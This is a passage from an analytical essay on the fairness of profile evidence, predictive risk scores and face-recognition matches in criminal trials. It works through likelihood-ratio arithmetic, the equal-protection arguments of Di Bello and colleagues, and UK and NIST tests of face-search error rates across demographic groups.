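Neither the 95% nor the 6% is reliable. The 95% was one official's estimate, and it covered only cases that customs had investigated, which may not resemble the smuggling that customs missed. The 6% does not appear in the court's opinion and looks too high for the region. *Asians in Minnesota, 2000* (Carlson, 2002) reports that Hmong people were 21.9% of Minnesota's 76,952 Asian residents in 1990. That is about 16,900 people statewide, while the Twin Cities region alone had more than two million residents. The same 95% looks more incriminating when the minority is smaller. If the true share was 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 95 and the relative risk almost 1,900.

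### Why better evidence makes the inequality worse

Ethnic profiles may be objectionable simply because they express a demeaning message about a group. Di Bello and O'Neil want an explanation that also covers other profiles. In one of their examples, a person with a burglary conviction is 125 times as likely to commit burglary as someone in the general population. In another, 20% of men who grew up in broken homes, are unemployed and are addicted to drugs commit serious violence, compared with 0.1% of people generally.

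Their argument compares a trial system that bans such evidence with one that admits it. If it is admissible, prosecutors will use it whenever it helps them, but they can use the violence profile only against defendants who fit it. Lawmakers can foresee this before any crime happens, because whether someone fits the profile doesn't depend on the details of a crime. Rational jurors convict more readily when the evidence as a whole is stronger. Admitting the profile therefore raises the risk of false conviction only for innocent defendants who fit it.

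The effect can be large. Suppose jurors convict when they think guilt is at least 90% likely. If a profile has a likelihood ratio of 16, the other evidence has to make guilt only 36% likely to convict a defendant who fits the profile, but 90% likely to convict anyone else. Many more innocent people will face evidence that reaches 36% than evidence that reaches 90%.

The extra risk could reduce an inequality if people who fit a profile otherwise faced a lower risk of false conviction than other defendants, but Di Bello and O'Neil see no reason to expect this. They note that many profiles pick out people who may already have worse lawyers, so profile evidence would more likely add to a disadvantage.

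Even careful jurors will leave defendants with unequal risks of false conviction when the evidence is a profile. Jurors can give less weight to a kind of evidence they know often misleads. But if they assess a profile correctly, they will count it against defendants who fit it and not against those who don't. They could keep the risks equal only by ignoring the profile or counting it against everybody, and on Di Bello and O'Neil's assumptions both would be errors.

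Developers who improve a score can therefore increase the extra risk of false conviction for innocent people who receive a high one. Suppose a high score has a likelihood ratio of 3, and further work on the program raises it to 10. With the 90% threshold, the rest of the case against an innocent person with a high score had to make guilt 75% likely before the improvement, but only has to make it 47% likely afterward.

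Risk scores fit Di Bello and O'Neil's description of profile evidence well. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy 2026) lists financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of friends or family among the variables that can raise a person's score. A defendant would have the same history whether or not they had committed the crime charged. Risk scores differ in that everybody has one, so a low score could help a defendant, as other exculpatory profiles do.

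### Motives

Motive evidence looks very similar. Prosecutors who show that a defendant had recently fought with the murder victim rely on the generalization that people are more likely to kill someone they have fought with. This evidence can incriminate only defendants who had such a fight. Courts still routinely admit motive evidence.

Di Bello and O'Neil explain the difference by what lawmakers can know in advance. Anyone might have a motive to kill someone, and the motive would count against them if that person were murdered. So before the crime, no type of person is immune to evidence of motive. But lawmakers know before any trial that people with no burglary conviction are immune to evidence of past burglaries. One could object that nobody can tell at birth who will become a burglar either. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that lawmakers judge the risk just before trials, when people's records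 already exist.

Motives are harder to classify when they come from someone's general circumstances. Poverty gives a person a reason to steal from almost anyone, and lawmakers know that some defendants are poor and others aren't. By Di Bello and O'Neil's reasoning, evidence that a defendant is poor should count as profile evidence even if the prosecutor calls it a motive. Evidence that the defendant owed the victim a debt due the next day should not, because it concerns this victim and this date. A program that rated defendants by their long-term debts would produce profile evidence, but one that found a threat to the victim among thousands of text messages would not.

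Evidence can also be called a "profile" even though the argument from unequal risk doesn't seem to exclude it. In *The Probative Values and Pitfalls of Drug Courier Profiles as Probabilistic Evidence*, Yin describes a traveler whom drug agents stop at Los Angeles airport because he fits a "drug courier profile". He had left Detroit earlier that day, paid cash for a one-way ticket back, and checked no luggage. These facts may be weak evidence, but they concern a single journey, and anyone might travel like that.

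### Profiles that only one principle forbids

Causal equal protection, the 2024 principle, leads to different conclusions about some of this evidence because it covers only risk that comes from a socially salient trait.

| Evidence of guilt | Equal protection (2020) | Causal equal protection (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Hmong descent, as in *Vue* | Breach | Breach |
| Violent upbringing | Breach | Breach if race, sex or class affects who has such an upbringing |
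| Gene variant linked to violence | Breach | No breach, unless a salient trait affects who carries it |
| Fight with the victim | No breach | No breach, unless a salient trait makes such evidence riskier for the innocent |

Di Bello and O'Neil's example uses the MAOA gene, and they suppose that people with its low-activity version are twice as likely to be violent or antisocial as people with the high-activity version. An innocent carrier did not choose the gene and cannot change it, and the extra risk at trial is as real as it would be if it came from race. Yet under the later principle, the carrier would usually have no complaint. This is a serious drawback of narrowing the principle, though a defender of the narrower version could still oppose the evidence because it does little to show who committed this particular crime.

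In practice the later principle may still exclude most profiles. Di Bello and colleagues cite a report to the US Congress that found 8.8 of every 1,000 Black children had been seriously harmed by abuse or neglect, compared with 4.6 of every 1,000 white children. If segregation and discrimination account for part of that difference, a score that counts childhood abuse will expose innocent Black defendants to extra risk of false conviction because of their race.

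The two rates alone don't prove this, because a correlation isn't enough to breach the 2024 principle. Anyone applying that principle to a score therefore needs to know what influences each of the score's inputs, which developers may not be able to say. The 2020 principle is easier to apply, because users need to know only that the score helps to prove guilt and that only some people have a high score.

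### This burglary or burglary in general

All of this assumes that fitting a profile makes a defendant more likely to be guilty as charged, which Di Bello and colleagues deny in their 2026 paper. They hold that a prior burglary conviction supports only the generic hypothesis that the defendant commits burglaries, not the specific hypothesis that the defendant committed the burglary on trial.

The likelihood ratio for the specific hypothesis compares the probability that whoever committed this burglary has a prior conviction with the share of people innocent of it who have one. Since burglars are rare, Di Bello and colleagues set the share among the innocent equal to the share in the whole population. The probability for the burglar is harder to set, because burglaries differ in place, time and method, and different kinds of people commit them. Di Bello and colleagues therefore reject two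 simple answers. The first is that this probability is also the population share, since a single burglary can't alter a person's history, which would make the ratio 1. The second is that it equals the share of all burglars who have prior convictions, which would make the record as strong against this defendant as it is in general.

They illustrate this with a made-up model in which prior offenders are 1% of the population and each of four settings accounts for a quarter of burglaries.

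| Setting | Burglars with a prior conviction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

If the burglary on trial took place in a wealthy area during the day, the correct ratio is 40, not 74. If nobody knew the setting, the ratio could be anything from 40 to 95, and Di Bello and colleagues conclude that it would be effectively undefined.

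But a ratio of 40 is strong evidence of guilt, and someone who didn't know the setting could also use the average ratio, which is 74. If the rest of the case makes guilt 50% likely, a ratio of 40 raises the probability to 97.6%, and a ratio of 74 raises it to 98.7%. Even from prior odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 40 gives a probability of 29%. Every figure in the table favors guilt, so the model supports the claim that the weight of a prior conviction is uncertain, but not that it has no weight.

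Di Bello and colleagues object to averaging. They compare the profile to testimony from an eyewitness when nobody knows how far away the witness was, how good the light was or whether the witness was wearing glasses. Such a witness might have done no better than chance, and they think a court should admit that it can't tell whether the testimony is evidence at all. The comparison doesn't fit their model, because no setting in it has a ratio near 1.

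A profile can be worthless in a particular case even when it is strong evidence in general, but someone has to show that the case is of that kind. Suppose employees who have passed a criminal record check commit a fifth of burglaries, and only 1% of these burglars have a prior conviction. If 92% of all other burglars have one, the share among all burglars is still 74%. A jury that heard only the 74% would think a prior conviction was powerful evidence. But if the burglar had used an employee's key, the true likelihood ratio might be 1, which would make a prior conviction no evidence of guilt.

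The 2026 paper is not quite consistent about the specific ratio. Its main argument is that the ratio is unknown, but it treats the ratio as close to 1 when it discusses rival theories. The difference matters because courts lose nothing by excluding the evidence if the ratio is 1, but may lose some accuracy if it is unknown.

Di Bello and colleagues also imagine a defendant whom other evidence makes 50% likely to have committed this burglary, and add infallible evidence that the defendant commits a burglary at some point in life. They say it isn't clear how this would raise the 50%, but it would in at least one case. Suppose a perfect test shows whether a person ever commits a burglary, without showing which one. The person who committed this burglary would certainly test positive. If only 1% of people innocent of it would too, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the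 probability of guilt from 50% to 99%. A prior conviction is weaker evidence because it concerns a different burglary, and many people who commit this kind of burglary may never have been caught before.

A better argument for their conclusion starts from the other half of the ratio, the share of innocent people who have prior convictions. The 1% figure is right for a resident picked at random, but police don't pick suspects at random. If they begin by questioning known burglars, perhaps half of the innocent people on trial for burglary will have prior convictions. Even if 95% of guilty defendants have them too, the ratio is only 1.9.

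Something similar may be true of the Vue brothers. An innocent person who picks up a smuggler's package is quite likely to be a friend or relative of the smuggler, and so of the same ethnic group. The brothers said that friends of their brother had arranged the delivery. Being Hmong would barely help distinguish a smuggler from a smuggler's unsuspecting friend, so the right ratio for someone caught with the package may have been much closer to 1 than to 16.

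"Weight unknown" is therefore easier to defend than "not probative", and the weight will often be far lower than the general statistics suggest. This leaves open whether an unknown weight is enough reason to exclude evidence. In *Decision-theoretic and risk-based approaches to naked statistical evidence*, Urbaniak, Kowalewska and Janda (2020) criticized Di Bello's earlier argument that the likelihood ratio is unknown for "naked" statistical evidence, where a statistic alone links the defendant to the crime. They objected that his analysis would also count against eyewitness testimony, and that rough estimates are often available for both. The objection has some force against the 2026 argument, since courts do hear witnesses whose reliability nobody can measure. But lawyers can question a witness about details such as the lighting, whereas finding out what a high score means for a daytime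 burglary in a wealthy area would require a study of such burglaries and the people police suspect of them.

The 2020 and 2026 arguments are partly in tension. If a profile really has a ratio of 1, rational jurors will ignore it and nobody's risk will change, so the argument from unequal risk doesn't apply. But real jurors who hear that Hmong people are 297 times as likely to smuggle opium may well not ignore it. Innocent defendants who fit the profile would then bear an extra risk of conviction with no gain in accuracy. If the profile does have weight, the court gains some accuracy, but these defendants still bear the extra risk. A prosecutor who proved that a score was informative about the crime on trial would therefore answer the 2026 objection but not the 2020 one.

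### Deterrence, autonomy and knowledge

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the resistance to profile evidence without appealing to equality. They argue that because a profile can be used against people whether or not they commit the crime, convicting on such evidence would give those who fit the profile less reason to obey the law. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that this matters only when the profile is nearly enough to convict by itself. Otherwise, someone who fits a smuggling profile but never touches a smuggler's package still has a good chance of staying out of prison. The explanation also rests on a harm to the public, weaker deterrence, when the objection seems to belong to the defendant. Adams (2023) makes a similar criticism in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*.

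The appeal to autonomy or individuality gives the defendant a complaint, which in one version is that jurors who rely on a profile treat the defendant merely as a member of a group. Di Bello and O'Neil think that we can use accurate generalizations and still treat someone as an individual, provided that we stay open to signs that this person is an exception. Trials meet that condition when the defense can present such signs and jurors take them seriously.

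Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right to be treated as an individual more strictly, requiring that people be able to anticipate which variables will be used to make predictions about them and to avoid those variables through intentional action. At trial, this would rule out evidence about parental neglect or genes, but it might allow evidence of a past burglary, which Di Bello and O'Neil would exclude. Someone who thinks it is fair to use offenders' records against them will prefer Jorgensen's view on this point.

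Sarah Moss's explanation is that legal proof requires knowledge. Jurors can't know from a generalization that a defendant is guilty if they bear in mind that the defendant may be an exception to it. On this view the wrong is convicting without knowledge, whereas Di Bello and O'Neil hold that admitting a profile wrongs innocent defendants who fit it even if the jury acquits them. Moss's view is also harder to apply when there is plenty of other evidence, as the Eighth Circuit thought there was against the Vues.

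Adams offers a further explanation based on a right to security. This right requires the state to be disposed to guard against wrongly harming defendants, even if it seldom harms them wrongly. Adams argues that a court fails to meet this requirement if it holds a bus company liable for an accident only because the company runs 80% of the city's buses. But Adams allows the same statistic as support for an eyewitness, and sets profiling aside as a separate issue. The account therefore doesn't explain what was wrong in the Vue case, where the statistic only supplemented other evidence. The argument from unequal risk does, because supplementary evidence can still lead a jury to convict.

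### Have prosecutors used scores this way?

There seems to be no well-known case of a prosecutor offering a predictive score to prove guilt. Trial courts don't publish most of their rulings on evidence, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. The American privacy organization EPIC has written that risk assessment tools "even contribute to determinations about guilt or innocence", but this general statement doesn't show how often that happens or whether a jury has ever seen a score.

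Slobogin (2025), in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, argues that the rules for scientific evidence should apply when experts predict dangerousness at sentencing and similar hearings. Courts would ask whether a prediction is relevant, how accurate it is and whether it adds anything to what they already know. A score offered to prove guilt would have to pass the same tests.

Prosecutors have offered profiles from human experts. Besides the Vue case, Temple Law School describes the recent prosecution of James Wells, in which profile testimony against the accused was found to have gone too far. If a risk score reaches a jury, it may well do so in the same way, through an expert who presents it as background to the rest of the case.

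## Judging tools that match a defendant to a trace

Like a profile, a match counts only against people with a particular trait. If a burglar leaves size 10 footprints, prosecutors can use them only against defendants who wear size 10. If a witness sees a Black man run from the house, the testimony helps to incriminate only Black men. Face recognition and DNA software also produce evidence against only the people who share a trait, though the traits are more specific. Yet courts routinely admit such evidence, and it doesn't seem unfair in the way the testimony about Hmong smugglers did.

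### Why a match is not a profile

Di Bello and O'Neil explain the difference by what lawmakers can know beforehand, as they do with motives. Lawmakers don't know what size shoe the next burglar will wear, or whom the next witness will describe. Anyone's DNA might turn out to match a sample, so innocent defendants of every type face some risk.

On this reasoning, even the original standard, which covers every trait, permits the footprint evidence. People who wear size 10 face a special risk only after this particular burglary, and lawmakers writing rules in advance had no reason to expect that size rather than another. The footprint example is therefore a weak reason to limit the standard to socially salient groups, although Di Bello and colleagues used it as one.

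The 2026 paper draws a different line, based on how the evidence is connected to the crime. If a witness reports seeing a young man at the scene, a young male defendant is more likely to be guilty. The sighting belongs to a particular time and place, and we presume that it has a causal connection to the crime. A statistic showing that young men commit more crimes of this type has neither feature, though it may seem to support guilt in the same way and uses the same trait, which is equally far from identifying one person. Di Bello and colleagues think the contrast is even starker if the witness saw a Black man.

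Causal equal protection needs its own explanation, because race plainly affects whether a defendant fits the witness's description. In the 2024 paper, Di Bello and colleagues model these cases so that a trait counts against someone only once evidence from the crime scene points to that trait. Because the trait then influences the verdict through the facts of the crime, they treat that influence as harmless.

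### Innocent people who share the trait

This modeling step is less convincing for an innocent Black defendant when the real culprit was also Black. The description fits the defendant because of two people's race:

defendant's race → match ← culprit's race

The match then affects the verdict. Assuming the defendant is innocent removes any influence of race that runs through their own guilt, but their race still affects the match. If this person had been white, the description would not have fitted, and they would have been less likely to go to prison. This influence runs through the facts of a crime that somebody else committed. Under the formula for causal equal protection, this single case counts as a breach.

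A better defense is to take the lawmakers' position again and average over all the crimes that might happen, though this doesn't guarantee equal risk. Other witnesses will describe white men, and innocent white defendants will then match. But a description is much stronger evidence against a member of a small minority.

Events in Oneonta, a small New York town, show how much stronger. The facts come from a federal appeals court's 2000 opinion, *Ricky Brown, on Behalf of Himself and All Other Persons Similarly Situated* (Justia). In 1992 someone with a knife attacked a 77-year-old woman at night. She never saw the attacker's face, but she told police he was a young Black man who had cut his hand in the struggle. The police got a list of Black male students from the local college and tried to question all of them. Then they stopped non-white people in the streets and looked at their hands.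 They questioned more than 200 people and caught nobody.

The court held that the police had acted on a legitimate description, not on a profile of violent criminals, and so had not violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. It acknowledged that such a search may heavily burden a small minority, since police can question every Black person in a mostly white town but not every white person. It also noted that race and gender alone will rarely justify a search or seizure.

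The town had about 10,000 residents and 7,500 students. By the opinion's figures, at most about 450 of these 17,500 people, or 2.6%, were Black. If the witness was right about the attacker's race, and everyone in town was otherwise equally likely to be guilty, her description has a likelihood ratio of about 39 against a Black suspect (1 divided by 0.026). If she had seen that the attacker was not Black, the ratio against a suspect who was not Black would have been only 1.03.

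An innocent Black resident would rarely fit a witness's description, but a match would be strong evidence of guilt. Other innocent residents would fit nearly every time, so a match would be almost no evidence of guilt. Suppose the rest of a case makes guilt 50% likely and jurors convict at 95%. For a Black defendant, a match with a ratio of 39 raises the probability of guilt to 97.5%, which is enough to convict. For anyone else, a ratio of 1.03 raises it only to 51%. In cases like this, only Black defendants are at risk of false conviction. If the rest of the case were already strong enough to convict, innocent Black defendants would have the advantage, because most descriptions would clear them and very few would clear other innocent defendants.

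Neither calculation accounts for police who look only for people who fit the description. In Oneonta, an innocent person who ended up on trial would almost certainly have been Black. A match is still easier to justify than a profile, since it starts from something a witness saw or a culprit left behind. But even if anyone could be matched, some people can run a much greater risk than others.

### Giving less weight to matches that are more often wrong

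The inequality is more obvious when the evidence is wrong more often about one group. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a review of many experiments which found that an innocent Black suspect is 56% more likely to be misidentified by a white witness than by a Black one. A defendant whose sample goes to a careless laboratory also runs a higher risk of a false DNA match. Evidence can mislead more often about some people even when witnesses and laboratories are equally good. People who live in high-crime areas are near crime scenes more often, so witnesses have more chances to mistake them for the culprit.

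Di Bello and O'Neil answer that jurors should give such evidence the weight it deserves. If innocent people in one group are more likely to be sighted or matched, that evidence has a lower likelihood ratio against its members. Rational jurors who know this will be less ready to convict on it. Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that the lower weight offsets the higher risk of a false match, and that admitting the evidence leaves innocent defendants with equal risks of false conviction.

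Jurors can do this only if they hear the error rates, and Di Bello and O'Neil acknowledge that jurors often don't. Equal protection therefore requires courts to admit statistics about laboratories and witnesses.

With a profile, correct weighing is what produces the inequality. With a match, it is supposed to remove it.

### Using race openly

Di Bello and colleagues connect the high-crime example to race through segregation. If past and present discrimination keeps Black people in neighborhoods with more crime, being Black makes an innocent person more likely to be seen near a crime scene. Their first version had a similar example about guns. People in violent neighborhoods own guns more often, so police are more likely to find a bullet in an innocent Black person's home that seems to match one from the scene.

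To correct for this, jurors would have to give the same sighting or bullet less weight against a Black defendant than against a white one. Race would then directly influence the verdict. Di Bello and colleagues accept this because they consider unequal risk unfair, not the use of race itself.

A white defendant might object that the court is treating the same evidence as stronger because of their race. The best reply is that the evidence is not the same. If innocent white people are seen near crime scenes less often than innocent Black people, a sighting is stronger evidence against a white defendant, and jurors who ignored this would overestimate the evidence against Black defendants.

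A more practical worry is that jurors may use race in ways they were not instructed to. Like the testimony in the Vue case, this correction would invite them to weigh a defendant's ethnicity, though in the defendant's favor. Some might take the reason for the correction, that Black people more often live in high-crime areas, as evidence that a Black defendant is more likely to be a criminal.

Courts can sometimes avoid this by using the cause of the errors instead of race. Suppose witnesses would see 80% of guilty people near the scene, 4% of innocent people who live in high-crime areas, and 1% of innocent people who live elsewhere. The likelihood ratio for a sighting is then 20 for defendants from high-crime areas and 80 for other defendants. Suppose also that 60% of innocent Black people and 10% of innocent white people live in high-crime areas. A juror who knew only a defendant's race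 would use the average rate for that race, which gives a ratio of about 29 for Black defendants and 62 for white defendants.

| Innocent defendant | Correct ratio | Ratio based on race alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black, high-crime area | 20 | 29 |
| Black, elsewhere | 80 | 29 |
| White, high-crime area | 20 | 62 |
| White, elsewhere | 80 | 62 |

Jurors would give the evidence against a white defendant from a high-crime area three times the weight it deserves. Adjusting for address is more accurate for everyone in the table, and nobody has to mention race. This works because race affects the sighting only through where people live. If a face recognition program confuses dark-skinned faces more often, there may be no substitute like address, and jurors will have to consider either appearance or race.

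### Whether the correction equalizes the risk

Di Bello and O'Neil assume that jurors are "rationally calibrated", which means that they are more likely to convict when the evidence is stronger. This assumption gives the direction of the correction but not its size, and a numerical calculation shows that the size matters.

Suppose a tool finds 90% of true matches in both groups, but its false match rate is 1 in 100 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B. The likelihood ratio of a match is then 90 for A (0.9 ÷ 0.01) and 900 for B (0.9 ÷ 0.001). Suppose also that police had evidence against every defendant before they ran the tool, that this evidence alone puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 10, and that jurors never convict without a match.

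Jurors who weigh a match perfectly will arrive at odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 90%) for a defendant from A and 90 to 1 (about 98.9%) for a defendant from B. The verdict then depends on the standard of proof.

| Probability needed to convict | Risk for innocent A | Risk for innocent B | Guilty A convicted | Guilty B convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 90% |

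If the standard of proof is 85%, a match is enough to convict a member of either group, so innocent defendants in A face ten times the risk of those in B, even though jurors correctly give A's matches a tenth of the weight. If the standard is 95%, a match is enough to convict only members of B, so all the risk falls on the group for which the tool is more accurate, again without any mistake by the jurors.

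The condition for equality is easy to derive. Let f be a group's false match rate and c the chance that jurors convict an innocent defendant who has a match. Since nobody is convicted without a match,

risk of false conviction = f × c

The two groups' risks are equal when

c(A) / c(B) = f(B) / f(A)

If h is the share of true matches that the tool finds, the likelihood ratio is h/f. When h is the same in both groups, f(B)/f(A) equals the likelihood ratio for A divided by the likelihood ratio for B. Equal risk of false conviction therefore requires an innocent defendant's chance of conviction after a match to be proportional to the likelihood ratio. If f is ten times as high for A as for B, and jurors convict half of B's innocent defendants who have a match, they must convict 5% of A's. Calibration implies only that they convict a smaller share of A's than of B's, which is not enough to make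 the risks equal.

Real cases vary more than this example, which makes the effect of the correction less abrupt. With a 95% standard, jurors convict a matching defendant from A if the other evidence makes guilt at least 17% likely, and one from B if it makes guilt at least 2% likely. Suppose the other evidence meets the 17% threshold for 40% of innocent defendants and the 2% threshold for 80%, in both groups. An innocent defendant's risk of conviction is then 0.4% in A (1% × 40%) and 0.08% in B (0.1% × 80%). If jurors had wrongly believed that a match was as strong against A as against B, A's risk would have been 0.8%. The correction halves A's risk but leaves it five times B's.

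If the other evidence is usually weak, the correction can go too far. Suppose that evidence reaches 17% for only 3% of innocent defendants and 2% for 60%. A's risk is then 0.03%, and B's is 0.06%. The risks would be exactly equal only if ten times as many innocent defendants reached 2% as reached 17%, and there is no reason to expect that ratio. Prosecutors seldom bring a case with almost nothing besides a match, so the correction will probably be too small more often than too large.

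The argument still fails if we allow for some convictions without a match. If jurors convict innocent defendants who have no match equally often in both groups, the risk of being convicted without a match is nearly the same for A and B. The extra chance of conviction that a match brings must then be proportional instead.

The published argument therefore establishes something weaker than its conclusion. Jurors who weigh matches correctly don't add their own errors to the tool's. This usually reduces the disadvantage of the group with more false matches, but it eliminates that disadvantage only by coincidence.

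### The guilty members of each group

Causal equal protection also requires that guilty defendants from both groups have the same chance of a false acquittal. No way of weighing the match can satisfy both halves of the principle here. Suppose jurors convict a share c of all defendants in a group who have a match, whether guilty or innocent. They then convict h × c of the guilty and f × c of the innocent, so a guilty defendant is h/f times as likely to be convicted as an innocent one. This is the likelihood ratio, which is 90 in A and 900 in B whatever the value of c.

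So if jurors convict half of B's matched defendants and 5% of A's, innocent members of both groups face a 0.05% risk of false conviction. But courts would convict 45% of guilty defendants from B and only 4.5% of those from A. Different standards of proof for the two groups would face the same limit. People who live among A's offenders might reasonably complain about the lower conviction rate, although equal risk would satisfy Di Bello and O'Neil's right, which belongs only to innocent defendants.

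The first version of the 2024 paper tentatively suggested that jurors don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness when they use diagnostic evidence, because they can remove the effect of prejudice and keep the information about guilt. This seems too optimistic for matching tools. Jurors use a match most accurately when they weigh it correctly, but equalizing the risk may require them to depart from that weighing and acquit members of A whom they believe to be guilty beyond the usual standard. To meet both halves of the principle without giving up accuracy, developers would have to reduce the tool's errors for A.

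### When the match comes before the suspicion

The derivation also depends on police having a suspect before they run the tool. Suppose they instead search a photo collection containing 100,000 innocent people from each group, and prosecutors try everyone the tool picks out. The tool wrongly picks 1,000 people from A and 100 from B. Every innocent defendant now has a match, so their risk of false conviction is c.

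If jurors convict 5% of the innocent defendants from each group, innocent defendants from both groups face the same risk. But 50 of the 1,000 from A go to prison, compared with 5 of the 100 from B. If jurors instead discount A's matches so heavily that they convict only 0.5% of A's innocent defendants, 5 people from each group go to prison, but an innocent defendant from B runs ten times the risk of one from A.

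So whether the correction creates or destroys equality depends on whether one starts counting at the search or at the trial. Di Bello and O'Neil start at the trial, which they treat as a separate stage. That works well when the police and the jury rely on different evidence. Here the same false match makes someone a defendant and then helps to convict them, so it seems artificial to ignore how much more often false matches happen to innocent people in A. Someone judging a match from a database search should calculate the risk of false conviction for the people in the database as well as for defendants, and should not expect one way of weighing the match to equalize both.

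## What tests and exoneration records show about unequal risk

The false match rates in these examples are made up. Testers can measure real ones because they choose the photographs and know who is in each of them. Nobody has that advantage in a criminal court, so there is much better evidence about how often software errs than about how often verdicts are wrong.

### Face searches in a police database

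UK police look for suspects by comparing photographs from investigations with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec program that runs these searches. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited through agencies for actors and extras and through the police cadets. They ran these against a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

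In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer had no photograph in the database, so any result was a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned a photograph. It depends on the threshold, which is the similarity score a photograph must reach for the program to return it.

| Threshold | Correct person found, if in the database | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
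|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so Black women account for nearly all of the 5.5%. Someone who compared rates only by race would overestimate the problem for Black men and underestimate it for Black women.

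It is much more certain that a gap exists at 0.80 than how large it is. The rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for white people, but the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. This suggests that all the false positives among white volunteers came from one person, and a second such person could have halved the ratio.

Age may also explain part of the gap between races, if the laboratory's Black volunteers were younger than its white ones. At the same threshold, the false positive rate was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory reports race and age separately, so its results don't show how much of the gap is due to age.

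At a threshold of 0.90, the program produced no false positives but missed more of the volunteers who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers in the database.

### Who bears the false matches

These rates classify each mistake by the person in the photograph that the police submit, but the person in danger is the one the program wrongly returns. If police search for an unknown robber and the program returns an innocent man from the database, he may become a suspect. The robber and the innocent man usually belong to the same group, since people tend to resemble others of their own sex and ethnicity, but the risks to them can differ a lot.

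The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition programs from many developers, gives a formula that shows why. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, the expected number of false matches within a group is roughly

searches × false match rate × photographs in the database

This holds for programs that compare the submitted photograph with each photograph in the database separately, which not all do. In NIST's example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, the searches produce about 200 false matches to women and 8 to men. The false positive rates are 20% and 0.8%, a ratio of 25.

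The ratio is different for the people in the database. The 200 false matches fall on 20,000 women, or 1 in every 100, while the 8 fall on 80,000 men, or 1 in every 10,000. A woman in the database therefore runs 100 times the risk of a man. Dividing the formula by the number of people in the database leaves

risk per person = searches × false match rate

An innocent person's risk of false conviction depends on how often the program mistakes people in their group for one another and how often police search for someone from that group. Even with a program equally accurate for everyone, innocent people would run a higher risk if police searched for members of their group more often.

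Using a threshold of 0.70, the National Physical Laboratory estimated that if police searched equally often for each sex and ethnic group, 37% of the top-ranked false candidates would be Black women and 4% would be white men. If the searches instead followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, 9% would be Black women and 29% white men. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

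Police can also search without a threshold, which NIST describes as the historical practice in law enforcement. The program then always returns a fixed number of candidates, all of them innocent if the culprit is not in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches for people who are not in the database, spread evenly across the groups. By the laboratory's figures, the top candidate without a threshold is a Black woman in about 20 of the searches and a white man in about 13. With a threshold of 0.70, the figures fall to about 13 and 1. Both groups are safer, but the ratio between them rises from about 1.5 to about 9. This resembles Rule 3, the earlier example in which a better program lowered everyone's risk but left it unequal. Here, though, police could remove the remaining inequality, at least in this test, by raising the threshold to 0.90, but they would miss more culprits.

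Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The actual database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, with more than 19 million custody photographs. Under NIST's formula, a larger database produces more false matches at the same threshold. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology counted 252,798 retrospective searches by UK police in 2024, so even a low false positive rate could give investigators many innocent people as possible matches.

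### The replacement program

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers. The algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. The lowest score for a correct match was 3981 and the highest for a false one was 3051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group.

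This is a big improvement, but a perfect test result doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If the searches were spread evenly among the volunteers, nearly 600 of the searches for people outside the database were for Black women. Even if every search were independent, a program with a true error rate of 0.1% would have a better than even chance of making no errors in 600 searches. The searches weren't independent, because each volunteer appeared in about ten of them. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, whereas a frame from a shop camera may be neither.

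At a looser threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men. The laboratory did not find the ethnic differences statistically significant, and its criteria count a system as equitable when the differences are not significant. With so few volunteers, however, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that innocent people face equal risks, as the standard requires. The Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec results said that operational testing of the replacement would begin in early 2026.

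Live face recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera, uses much smaller watchlists. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimated one false alert for every 5,700 passersby not on the watchlist, with a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000. That estimate was based on false alerts for only three volunteers: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The testers judged the system not equitable at a threshold of 50, where the differences between groups became statistically significant.

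### Differences between programs

NIST's tests cover many more people. In its main test of database searches, NIST compares 858,098 photographs from visa-style applications with a database of 727,975 photographs from border crossings. It classifies people by sex and region of birth because it has no data on their ethnicity. NIST sets each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database return a false match.

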